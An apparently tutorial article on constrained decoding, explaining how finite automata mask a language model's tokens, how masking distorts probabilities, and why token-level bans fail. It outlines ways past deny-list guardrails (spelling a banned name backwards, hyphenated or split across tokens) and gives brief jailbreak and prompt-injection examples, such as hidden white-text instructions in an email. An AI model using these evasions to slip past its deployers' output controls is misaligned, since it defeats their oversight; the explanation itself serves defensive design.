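# Restricting language model output with finite automata, and how re-encoded text gets around the restriction

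## Background: language models, automata and output guardrails

Constrained decoding restricts a language model to producing strings that fit a given pattern. The pattern may be a date, a choice among a few permitted answers, or a record in JSON, the plain-text format that most web programs use to exchange data. In the simplest case, the component that enforces the pattern is a finite automaton, a small abstract machine that mathematicians have studied since the mid-twentieth century. Developers mostly use constrained decoding so that other software can read the model's output. It is also appealing as a guardrail, a control outside the model that limits what a deployed system can output.

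### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are fragments of text, often whole words or pieces of words. It can only emit tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. A vocabulary usually has between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, according to Guidance, an open-source project for constrained decoding that Microsoft released in 2023. The open model family Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens (Asadulaev, *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, 2026).

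Token boundaries depend more on how often strings appear in the training text than on grammar. In an example from Guidance, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama model (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the 39-character JSON record `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. The word "question" is one token, while "ULTIMATE" takes three ("U", "LT" and "IMATE"). A single token holds the key's closing quotation mark, the colon and the value's opening quotation mark.

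To write, the model takes the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole output t₁…tₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(t₁…tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

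This loop does not rule out any token. Training makes a misplaced bracket unlikely, but small risks add up over a long output. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the format, a 300-token record comes out intact with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, so roughly one record in four is broken. Constrained decoding removes the risk by setting the probability of every format-breaking token to zero before sampling.

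### Finite automata and regular expressions

Something has to determine which tokens would break the format, and this is the automaton's job. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, define a finite automaton by five parts:

- an alphabet Σ, the set of symbols that the automaton reads;
- a finite set Q of states;
- one start state I in Q;
- a set F of accepting states, also in Q;
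- a set E of edges, each of which leads from one state to another and carries a symbol from the alphabet (or no symbol at all, in which case the automaton can follow the edge without reading anything).

The automaton accepts a string if some path along the edges begins at I, spells out the string and ends in F. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts it.

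Take a company whose ticket codes consist of the letter A or B followed by one or more digits. The alphabet is A, B and the ten digits, and three states are enough:

| State | On A or B | On a digit | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | go to q₁ | no edge | no |
| q₁ | no edge | go to q₂ | no |
| q₂ | no edge | stay in q₂ | yes |

The automaton accepts the string "A42", which takes it from q₀ to q₁ and then to q₂, where it stays. It rejects "A" because it ends in q₁, which is not an accepting state. It rejects "4A" at the first character because no edge leaves q₀ on a digit. The loop at q₂ lets three states cover infinitely many codes. But the automaton keeps no record of the text except its current state, which is the same after two digits as after two thousand.

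Programmers would normally write the same pattern as a regular expression, here `[AB][0-9]+`. Regular expressions and automata describe exactly the same languages, a result that Koo and colleagues trace to Stephen Kleene's work of 1951. Each piece of an expression can be converted to a piece of an automaton. A single character becomes an edge. When one expression follows another, edges connect the accepting states of the first automaton to the start of the second. A choice between expressions adds a new start state with an edge into each automaton, and repetition adds an edge from the end of an automaton back to its beginning. Converting an automaton to an expression involves removing its states one by one and replacing the routes through each removed state with new edges, each labelled with an expression for the routes it replaces.

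Automata built this way often allow more than one move on the same symbol. Koo and colleagues give the example `a+|ab`, which matches either a run of a's or the string "ab". After one "a", the automaton could be in either branch. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott showed in 1959 how to remove this ambiguity by building a second automaton whose states are sets of the original's states. In the example, the first "a" leads to a single state that covers both branches, then another "a" leaves only the run possible, while a "b" leaves only "ab". The new automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one move per symbol, so running it only requires looking up the next state. It can be much larger than the original, with up to 2ⁿ states if the original has n.

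A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a separate state for every depth. For this reason, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a system built on context-free grammars, a more expressive notation in which a rule can refer to itself. The corresponding machine is an automaton with a stack, which keeps track of the brackets still open. A finite automaton is enough for formats with a fixed maximum depth.

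### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An automaton can serve as a restriction in two opposite ways. Imagine that the company above runs a support assistant, a language model that reads customers' emails and files each one in a queue. The company wants output of this form and no other:

`{"queue":"billing","ticket":4071}`

The regular expression `\{"queue":"(billing|delivery|returns)","ticket":[1-9][0-9]{3}\}` describes the permitted records. Its automaton is an allow-list that accepts 27,000 strings (three queues times 9,000 ticket numbers) and rejects everything else. The assistant cannot output an apology, a link or the name of a fourth queue.

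Now suppose the company also offers a chat window where the assistant answers in ordinary prose, and management does not want it to mention a competitor called Zaf. A deny-list automaton for this ban needs four states, which record how much of the name has just appeared: nothing, "Z", "Za" or "Zaf". A letter that does not continue the name sends the automaton back to the first state, or to the second if the letter is "Z". The automaton cannot leave the fourth state, which is the only one that does not accept. The language of this automaton is every string that does not contain "Zaf".

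Allow-lists and deny-lists are closely related mathematically. If a deterministic automaton has an edge for every symbol in every state, swapping its accepting and non-accepting states makes it accept exactly the strings it used to reject. In practice, the two differ in how they handle strings that nobody thought of when writing the list. The record format is an allow-list, so it rejects all of them, while the ban on "Zaf" is a deny-list and lets through "zaf", "Z-a-f" and "the other firm on your street".

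Commercial features mostly suit allow-lists. A programmer would usually write a ban with a negative lookahead, which is notation for "not followed by", but Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists lookaheads among the features its patterns do not support. The programmer would have to write the ban as a longer expression without them. The tools do offer deny-lists, but for narrower purposes. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) includes a setting that excludes given strings from part of an output. Its example uses this setting to keep the markers around a model's reasoning out of the final answer.

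An allow-list can also leave part of the output almost unrestricted. If the company adds a `"reply"` field to the record that accepts any JSON string, the automaton still fixes the braces, keys and queue names, but the model can write nearly anything between the quotation marks of the reply. Many schemas in everyday use have a field like this.

### Why developers constrain formats

The original motive for constrained decoding was to produce output that programs can parse, which has little to do with safety. A missing comma or field can stop a program that receives the output. The developers of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, compare constrained decoding to the validation that web services apply to incoming data. Before constrained decoding was widely available, developers asked for the format in the prompt, checked the result and tried again if it failed.

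In 2024, OpenAI published figures on how well the alternatives worked. On its test of complex JSON schemas (a schema specifies the fields a record must have and the type of each), an older GPT-4 model followed the schema less than 40% of the time. Training a newer model on such schemas raised this to 93%, and constraining its output raised it to 100%. Those models are long out of date, but formats have also become more demanding. MLC, which develops the XGrammar library, writes that an agent (a model that acts by calling other programs) may now have hundreds of tools, each with its own format. In its 2026 tests on four models, constraints made every tool call conform to its schema and made the calls more accurate, especially for smaller models.

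All the largest providers now offer the feature. OpenAI launched it in August 2024 and, according to Guidance, had moved it by May 2025 to llguidance, the engine that Guidance uses. Anthropic began a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Google's *Structured outputs* describes the equivalent for Gemini. In each case the developer supplies a schema written in a supported subset of JSON Schema and receives records that match it.

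Developers can choose from several libraries for open models. Outlines introduced the approach based on finite automata in 2023 and still uses it, turning a JSON schema into a regular expression and then into an automaton over the model's tokens. Outlines' *Structured Generation Backends* explains that the library passes context-free grammars to llguidance by default. XGrammar's developers say it is the default in most engines that serve open models, including vLLM. llguidance is also available in vLLM, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and in Chromium, the code base of Google's Chrome browser.

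The guarantee has exceptions, which matter more when someone relies on the format for protection. Anthropic notes that an output may depart from the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit. Fixed choices may be capitalized differently than in the schema, so a program that checks for an exact match can fail on a value the schema should have excluded. The schema for a reply also does not apply to the reasoning a model writes before it.

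### From parsing to guardrails

A model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, or a user may talk it out of following one, but once an automaton has set a token's probability to zero, no prompt can make the model sample it. Automata could therefore appeal to someone who wants to stop a model from producing certain content, and some uses already go beyond syntax. Koo and colleagues propose an automaton that accepts only passages copied from a given text, to reduce fabrication. With it, the support assistant could quote a customer's email but could not make up a quotation. It could still pick a misleading passage or repeat a customer's false statement.

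An automaton can guarantee that a model outputs one of three queue names, but not that the model chooses the right one. OpenAI warned at launch that the values inside a valid record may be wrong, and Google tells developers to check them. MLC recommends XGrammar for enforcing formats and advises against using it to change the meaning of a response.

How useful the guarantee is as a guardrail depends heavily on who writes the constraint, who writes the prompt, whose text the model reads, and who or what reads the output. These differ between systems.

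| System | Writes the constraint | Writes the prompt | Whose text the model reads | Reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant that files emails | the company | the company | customers | a ticketing program |
| Chat window with a ban on "Zaf" | the company | the company and the customer | the customer | the customer |
| Model provider's structured outputs | the developer | the developer | anyone the developer chooses | the developer or their software |

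The company that files emails controls the constraint, and the program that reads the records uses them only to sort tickets. The provider has much less control. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* offers adherence to a schema that the developer defines, so if the provider needs to stop the developer, the constraint is set by the very person it should restrict. The constraint may even work against the provider by leaving the model no permitted way to refuse.

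The same roles distinguish two kinds of attack that people often confuse. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce output that its provider forbids. A very mild example is a customer who persuades the chat assistant to praise Zaf by presenting the request as a word game. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email to the support desk might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to file every complaint under "returns".

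The allow-list limits the damage from that email. The attacker may get the assistant to choose the wrong queue, but cannot make it send a message or open a link, because no permitted record can encode either action and the ticketing program would not act on such a record. In the chat window, the person who wants the forbidden text also reads it, so a customer who asks for the competitor's name spelled backwards or with hyphens between the letters can easily reconstruct it.

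## How an automaton over characters becomes a mask over tokens

The automaton for ticket codes reads one character at a time, while the model writes whole tokens. Before each token, the decoder (the program that runs the model and picks its tokens) therefore has to find which tokens the automaton could read from its current state. Some early tools did this by trying the whole vocabulary every time. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, avoids this with an index that lists the readable tokens for each state. A program can build the index once, before the model writes anything, because the set of readable tokens depends only on the automaton's state and there are finitely many states.

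### The token index

A toy example from Koo and colleagues is small enough to work through in full. The pattern `(foo)+d` matches one or more repetitions of "foo" followed by a "d". The vocabulary has five tokens: "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food". The automaton over characters looks like this:

| State | Just read | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing | "f" to 1 |
| 1 | "f" | "o" to 2 |
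| 2 | "fo" | "o" to 3 |
| 3 | "foo" | "f" to 1, "d" to 4 |
| 4 (accepting) | the final "d" | none |

To build the index, the program takes each token and finds the states that have an edge for its first character. From each of these states, it follows the token's characters through the automaton. If an edge is missing, it drops that attempt. If it reaches the end of the token, it adds the token and the state where it ended to the list for the state where it began.

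The token "for" fails from state 0, since "f" and "o" lead to state 2 and no edge leaves state 2 on an "r". The token "food" leads to state 4 from state 0, and also from state 3, because another repetition of "foo" can begin there. The finished table gives the next state for every token the automaton can read. It has an extra column for the end-of-text token, a special token that ends a model's output.

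| State | f | oo | foo | for | food | end of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| 1 | – | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – | stop |

The start state permits "f", "foo" and "food". The token "food" spans two parts of the expression, the last repetition of "foo" and the "d". The table contains two routes from state 0 to state 3, because the model can write "foo" as one token or as "f" and "oo". State 2 is never reached, since no token leads into it.

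### Masking and sampling

With the table in place, the decoder repeats the same steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The decoder looks up the row for the current state and sets the probability of every token without an entry to zero. This is the token mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is called renormalising.
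4. The sampler draws a token.
5. The automaton moves to the state given in the table.

Suppose the model in the toy example would most like to begin with "for". With invented probabilities, the first step could look like this:

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted in state 0 | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| oo | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| foo | 0.20 | yes | 0.50 |
| for | 0.50 | no | 0 |
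| food | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| end of text | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the decoder divides each token's probability by 0.40. If the sampler draws "f", the automaton moves to state 1, where "oo" is the only permitted token. Its probability becomes 1, even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million. "oo" leads to state 3, where the sampler might draw "food". That leads to state 4, where the model can only stop, and the output is "foofood".

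Looking up a row takes about the same time regardless of vocabulary size. Willard and Louf compared their index with the 2023 version of Guidance, which matched the pattern against the whole text so far and went through all 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary at every step. Guidance's running time grew steeply with the length of the output. Guidance has since changed its engine.

### Detokenizing as a transducer

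Willard and Louf wrote their own procedure for building the index. Koo and colleagues built such an index using standard operations on automata. They started with a transducer, an automaton that writes symbols as it reads. Theirs reads tokens and writes characters, so it turns a model's output back into text.

The transducer starts and ends in one main state. Each token has a loop that leaves this state and returns to it. The loop writes the token's characters one by one and reads the token on its last edge. For "food", it writes "f", "o" and "o" without reading anything, then reads the token "food", writes "d" and returns to the main state. Tokens that begin with the same letters can share the first edges of their loops.

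Composition then feeds the transducer's output into the character automaton. Each state of the combined machine pairs a transducer state with an automaton state. The automaton must read each character the transducer writes, and if the automaton has no edge for that character, the combined machine cannot take the step. Starting in state 0, the loop for "food" moves the automaton through states 1, 2 and 3 to state 4, while the loop for "for" gets stuck in state 2. Rabin and Scott's construction then removes the steps that read nothing, which leaves a deterministic automaton whose edges are labeled with whole tokens.

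In this version, the transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so a developer can build it once per model, and the character automaton depends only on the pattern, so it works with any model. Composition is a well-studied operation, and fast software for it already exists. In 2024, Koo and colleagues measured compile times about 7,000 times shorter than those of Outlines at the time. Compiling a JSON schema took a few milliseconds instead of tens of seconds, which made it practical to accept a new pattern with every request.

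### What the mask guarantees

Koo and colleagues prove that the combined automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the text it spells matches the pattern. The constraint is therefore sound, meaning that every finished output matches. It is also complete, meaning that the mask never blocks a sequence of tokens that spells a matching text. The only matching texts the model cannot write are those that the vocabulary cannot spell. For example, if a pattern allows hexadecimal numbers but the vocabulary only covers the digits 0 to 9, the model cannot write any number that contains a letter.

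The proof is about finished outputs, so the decoder must also allow the end-of-text token in accepting states and no others. With the automaton for ticket codes, the model may stop after "A4" or add another digit, but it may not stop after "A".

The decoder must also avoid dead states, from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a token as valid only if it leads to a live state. The check has to consider tokens as well as characters. Suppose the toy vocabulary also had the token "fo", which would lead to state 2. From there, the character "o" leads to state 3, but the vocabulary has no token "o", and "oo" is one letter too long, so the next mask would block every token. Most real vocabularies include every individual byte as a token, which prevents this particular problem.

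Dead states can also appear when a developer combines two constraints, such as a record format and a ban on a word, because one constraint may block the only continuation that the other allows. *Fast, High-Fidelity LLM Decoding with Regex Constraints* (Tran-Thien, 2024) combines a pattern with a second automaton and has to search for the pairs of states from which both can still accept. On a sample of JSON patterns, the search took 27 seconds per pattern, far longer than building the pattern's own automaton.

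A mask that is complete for its automaton can still block valid output, because the automaton may be stricter than the format its author had in mind. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies this for TypeScript, a programming language. Its constraint covered only part of the language and, in one example, blocked a call to a function not yet defined, so the model had to call an existing function instead. Under such an incomplete constraint, the model produced programs to which it would otherwise have assigned very low probability, and fewer of them worked.

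### Finishing within a token limit

Developers normally set a maximum number of tokens for an output. If the model reaches it in the middle of a record, the output is the start of a valid record, but a program cannot parse it. Ordinary masking does not prevent this because it only checks that some valid ending exists, however long. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening braces. Every brace is permitted because the model could still close them later, but it may reach the token limit before it does.

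Raising the token limit does not necessarily help. When *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) increased it from 512 to 4,096 on JSON tasks, the share of outputs that satisfied the schema barely rose and stayed well below 100% for all the existing methods and models tested. The paper attributes this to the fact that a decoder can go on opening objects and lists indefinitely, because nothing steers it towards an accepting state.

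A better solution is to compute, for each state, the fewest tokens needed to reach an accepting state, using a standard shortest-path algorithm. In the toy example, this number is 1 for states 0 and 3 (the token "food"), 2 for state 1 ("oo" and then "food") and 0 for state 4. The decoder then permits a token only if the model could still finish in the tokens that remain after it. If the model is in the start state with two tokens left, not counting the end-of-text token, it can write "foo" or "food" but not "f", because finishing after "f" takes two more tokens. With one token left, it must write "food".

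Several groups published versions of this rule in 2026. Asadulaev proves that the rule makes every output valid whenever a valid output can fit within the limit, and that no less restrictive rule can guarantee this. Under tight limits, all 90 of his test outputs were valid with the rule and only 3 without it. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, apply the idea to JSON grammars, where the count must also include the brackets still open. Dang and colleagues compute the mask with matrix operations on a graphics processor. In their test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to write function calls in JSON within 128 tokens. Its output satisfied the schema about 95% of the time with ordinary masking and always with the budget rule. Generation took 1.10 times as long with the budget rule as with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking.

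A simpler alternative is to reserve a few tokens at the end for closing brackets, but the right number depends on the format. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) tested two notations for writing the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Unfinished graphs needed at most 8 more tokens in one notation and up to 40 in the other, where a fixed reserve would leave less room for the content.

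The budget rule ensures that the output ends properly, but the content may still suffer. If the support assistant is still writing a customer reply when the limit approaches, the mask will eventually force it to close the quotation marks, perhaps mid-sentence, leaving a record that parses but contains an incomplete reply. Kato and Tarashima therefore combine their mask with search methods that compare several continuations before choosing one.

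### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Although the mask only removes forbidden tokens, it changes the model's preferences among the permitted outputs because it renormalises one token at a time. Suppose the support assistant reads an email from a customer who was charged twice. It can only answer "billing", "delivery" or "returns", but without the mask it might well write "refunds", which is not one of the queues. It would write "returns" and "refunds" as two tokens each, both starting with "re".

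Say the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.38, "delivery" 0.02 and "re" 0.60. After "re", it would write "funds" 95% of the time and "turns" 5%. Without a constraint, it writes "returns" with a probability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. But the mask permits "re", since it could be the start of "returns", and then blocks "funds", so every output that starts with "re" becomes "returns".

| Queue | No constraint | Valid outputs only, renormalised | Masking token by token |
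|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| delivery | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| returns | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| invalid ("refunds") | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows what the company would get if it let the model write freely and tried again after every invalid answer. This preserves the relative probabilities the model gives the three queues, and "billing" is by far the most likely. With masking, the most likely answer is "returns", to which the model gave a very low probability.

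*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the effect using the share of probability that falls on permitted tokens at each step, α. If p(x) is the probability of a valid output x without the constraint, masking changes it to

q(x) = p(x) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)

The product differs between outputs. For "billing" it is 1, assuming the model always ends the word there. For "returns" it is 0.05, because the model gives most of the probability after "re" to other continuations, so the probability of "returns" rises twentyfold. Outputs gain the most when the model gives their beginning a high probability and the rest a low one.

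This can happen even if the model gives every string the same probability. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five binary digits at random, and the format permits only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

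Tran-Thien measured the distortion on the open model Mistral-7B. He asked it which US president had belonged to a certain fraternity and permitted only the first names William (the correct answer) and Theodore. Without a constraint, William had 86% of the two names' combined probability. Masking reduced this to 53%, mainly because the common word "The" is also the start of "Theodore". When the decoder permitted only the tokenizer's usual way of splitting each name, the figure returned to 86%.

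*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining a model's final answer generally improves it, and the formula supports part of this argument. No α is larger than 1, so dividing by the α values never makes a valid output less likely. If the correct answer is valid, the model is at least as likely to give it as it was without the constraint.

But masking can turn invalid answers into valid ones that are wrong. In the example, the assistant picks the right queue 38% of the time with or without the mask. Without the mask, most of the failures are invalid records, which the ticketing program would reject. The mask makes every record valid, so 62% go to the wrong queue and nothing alerts the company. For a guardrail, this may be worse than an error message. If the format has no place for a refusal, the mask can also make a model that was about to refuse give a valid but wrong answer.

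### Correcting the distortion

Retrying until the output is valid gives exactly the right probabilities, but it is practical only if valid outputs are common. In the example, 43% of the free outputs are valid, so the company would need 2.3 attempts on average. For a long record that the model rarely gets right, it might need thousands.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Dang and colleagues build on, takes less computation. The decoder writes several drafts at once, using masks. After each token it gives every draft a weight, which with ordinary masking is the α of that step. It then draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so drafts with low weights tend to disappear and those with high weights get copied. Suppose the decoder starts 100 drafts for the email above, of which 60 begin with "re", 38 with "billing" and 2 with "delivery". At the next step, each of the 60 gets a weight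 of 0.05, so together they count for 3. The new set will have about 88 drafts with "billing", 5 with "delivery" and 7 with "returns", which matches the correct probabilities.

The method becomes exact as the number of drafts grows, but each draft takes computing time. Dang and colleagues reduce the number needed with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. Its simplicity makes it possible to compute the total probability of all valid continuations, so it can be used to flag beginnings like "re" before the sampler picks them. In their tests on function calls, 16 drafts gave the correct call 71.6% of the time with the hidden Markov model and 69.7% without it. With a single draft, there was practically no gain. Generation took between 3 and 10 times as long as without a constraint, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

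SHIM, a system by Özgü and colleagues, corrects the probabilities without extra drafts. It multiplies the probability of each permitted token by an estimate of how likely the model is to produce a valid output after it. In the example, the right factor is 0.05 for "re" and 1 for the other two tokens, which again gives 0.03, 0.38 and 0.02 before renormalising. To learn these factors, SHIM samples 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and records which are valid. A small statistical model then predicts validity from the candidate token and the position in the grammar.

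On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, SHIM's output distribution was 4 to 5 times closer to the correct one, in KL divergence, than that of plain masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction is approximate because the estimate ignores most of what the model has written. The assistant may be at the same point in the format whether it follows a complaint about a double charge or a question about opening hours, but the right factors could be quite different.

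*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes another remedy, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the constrained answer with the draft in view. If the model has already chosen "billing" in the draft, it is less likely to start the answer with "re". All of these methods preserve the format guarantee because they only change the odds among permitted tokens.

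### Nested formats and the stack

A finite automaton can handle nested JSON only up to a maximum depth, and the number of states it needs grows quickly with that depth because JSON has two kinds of brackets. Its state has to record which kinds are open and in what order. There are 2,047 possible combinations with a maximum depth of 10 and more than two million with a depth of 20, and each needs at least one state.

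Most applications avoid the problem because they use a fixed schema. Koo and colleagues point out that the records matching a particular schema usually form a regular language, even though JSON as a whole does not. The schema for the ticket records always has one level of braces, so the automaton doesn't have to count them. The exception is a schema that refers to itself, such as one where a comment may contain a list of replies, each of which is a comment with its own replies.

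When a schema refers to itself, as when a comment contains replies that are also comments, the decoder needs a stack, a list in which it can add or remove items only at the top. When the model starts a reply, the decoder adds a note of where to continue in the outer comment. When the reply ends, it removes the note and continues from there. Koo and colleagues show that their transducer composes with a stack automaton just as it does with a finite one. A token such as "]]" then closes two lists and removes two notes. Because the mask depends on the stack as well as the state, the decoder cannot prepare a complete table in advance. Asadulaev limits the stack to 64 notes and proves that a token's effect depends only on the notes it removes, which keeps the tables small.

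Even a regular format can need a very large automaton. Dang and colleagues built one for the grammar of the database language SQL. Over characters, it had about 8,000 states in nondeterministic form, which allows several moves on the same character, and about 57,000 in deterministic form. Over tokens, the nondeterministic form grew to 32,000 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one. Their method therefore works directly with nondeterministic automata.

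### Speed

Today, applying a constraint usually takes little time compared with running the model. On a data-centre graphics processor handling 16 requests at a time, Dang and colleagues measured 1.69 milliseconds per token without a constraint and 1.83 with ordinary masking. Engines differ mainly in how much they compute in advance. A full table makes each step fast but takes time to build and uses a lot of memory. Asadulaev calculates that, for a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, a table needs 77 megabytes for an automaton with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 1,970.

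*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares ways to restrict a model that must choose from a list of up to 10,000 tool names. With the longest list, llguidance, which prepares very little in advance, was ready in 24 milliseconds, while XGrammar took 239. The paper's own method needed more preparation than llguidance but then computed each mask over 100 times faster. For a typical name of 5 to 10 tokens, its masks took about 5 microseconds in total, compared with 500 for llguidance.

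Which engine is fastest depends on the format. *GRID* (2026) found llguidance to be the fastest existing engine for a subset of SQL. In MLC's tests on tool calls, llguidance took about 250 microseconds per token for OpenAI's format and more than 1,000 for Llama's. The original XGrammar was quick at each step but took over a second to compile the formats. XGrammar-2 cut the compile time to about 10 milliseconds, which matters for agents whose tools change during a conversation.

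Free text inside a format creates a different problem, because a state that accepts almost any character has an edge for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues replace these edges with a precomputed mask, such as one that allows every token without a line break.

Constraints can make generation faster. Wherever the format allows only one continuation, the decoder can write it without running the model. In the ticket records, for instance, the text between the queue name and the ticket number is always the same. Asadulaev's engine writes such stretches directly. It also recomputes each mask on the graphics processor in 7 to 18 microseconds, so it does not need a table. On six extraction tasks with a small Qwen model on a laptop, the engine wrote 31% of the tokens without running the model. It finished in 1.89 seconds, while llguidance took 2.41 seconds with a similar shortcut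 and 3.34 seconds without it.

### Diffusion language models

Everything so far assumes that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks, predict all the positions at once, keep some of the predictions and blank out the rest, and repeat until the text is complete. Within each round, the model chooses the token for each position independently of the others.

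Ordinary masking fails when a model chooses characters for several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character format for decimal numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is allowed in either position. But if the model chooses a point for both, the result is "..", which is not a number. No mask for a single position can prevent this without also excluding valid numbers.

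Their solution is to compute, for each position and each state of the automaton, the total probability of all the ways to complete the text from there. The computation starts at the end. After the last position, this probability is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. For each earlier position i, a program works it out from the position after it:

βᵢ₋₁(s) = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · βᵢ(next state after reading v in s)

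Here pᵢ(v) is the model's probability for token v at position i. The decoder then picks tokens from left to right, each with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) times the β of the state that v leads to. If that state has no valid ending, its β is zero and the decoder never picks v, so the text always fits the format.

With a deterministic automaton, this method gives exactly the right probabilities within each round and avoids the distortion that affects left-to-right models. It works because the choices within a round are independent, so only the automaton's state links one part of the text to the next. In a left-to-right model, every prediction depends on all the previous tokens, and there are far too many possible continuations to add up their probabilities. The method only approximates the right probabilities for the diffusion model's output as a whole, because the model makes new predictions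 in every round.

Going through the text position by position more than doubled the running time in Dang and Ermon's tests. They reduced the extra time to 4% by choosing the automaton's state in the middle of the text first. The two halves are then independent, so the decoder can split each again and work on all the pieces in parallel.

The benefit depended on how often the model broke the format on its own. On a test of function calls in JSON, the constraint raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the decoder always chose the most probable tokens. When it sampled at random, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, because most of the unconstrained outputs had been invalid. On database queries, accuracy only rose from 52.7% to 53.0% without random sampling. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100% on a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using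 three given numbers. However, the automaton for this puzzle accepted only correct calculations that ended in the target, so building it had effectively solved the puzzle before the model began.

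## Characters, bytes and tokens: where the alphabets fail to match

People write patterns in characters, models output tokens, and computers store text as bytes. The token index translates between characters and tokens, and its guarantee holds as long as the translation is exact. Tools that skip the translation or get part of it wrong may let forbidden text through or crash on text that the pattern allows.

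### One string, many token sequences

A tokenizer splits a given text into the same tokens every time, but a model can often produce that text from several different token sequences, as with "foo" in the toy example.

*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of eight tokens: "a", "b", "n", "s", "ba", "na", "ban" and "bana". These can spell "bananas" in twelve ways, which can be counted by working through the word from left to right. The number of ways to spell the text up to each point is the sum, over every token that could come last, of the number of ways to spell the text before that token.

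| Text so far | Possible last tokens | Ways to spell it |
|---|---|---|
| b | b | 1 |
| ba | a, ba | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| ban | n, ban | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| bana | a, na, bana | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| banan | n | 6 |
| banana | a, na | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| bananas | s | 12 |

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap either is or isn't a token boundary. The word therefore has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ token sequences, which is 64 for "bananas". Real vocabularies also allow many sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds for "Hello, world".

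An automaton over tokens covers all the sequences without listing them. For "bananas" it needs eight states, one for the start and one after each letter, and each of the twelve sequences is a route through these states.

### Banning tokens and banning strings

Suppose the company with the chat window tries to block the name "Zaf" by setting the probability of the token "Zaf" to zero at every step. The model can still write "Za" and then "f". If the vocabulary contains "Z", "a", "f", "Za", "af" and "Zaf", there are four ways to write the name, and the ban blocks only one. Banning "Za" and "Z" as well would block all four, but the assistant would then struggle to write other names that start with Z, such as Zoe or Zurich.

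*Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) describes this problem in a writing assistant that filters the vocabulary token by token. Such filters rely on the model writing each word in one step, which it often doesn't. The paper points to an older model, Transformer-XL, whose 267,735 tokens are whole words. Today's models write in pieces of words, so a filter on single tokens reliably bans only very short strings, such as one English letter, which always lies inside a single token.

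The deny-list automaton from the first section solves the problem once a program converts it to read tokens instead of characters. The table below gives the next state for each token, and a dash means the mask blocks the token.

| Text so far ends in | Z | a | f | Za | af | Zaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither "Z" nor "Za" (state 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – |
| "Z" (state 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
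| "Za" (state 2) | 1 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | – |

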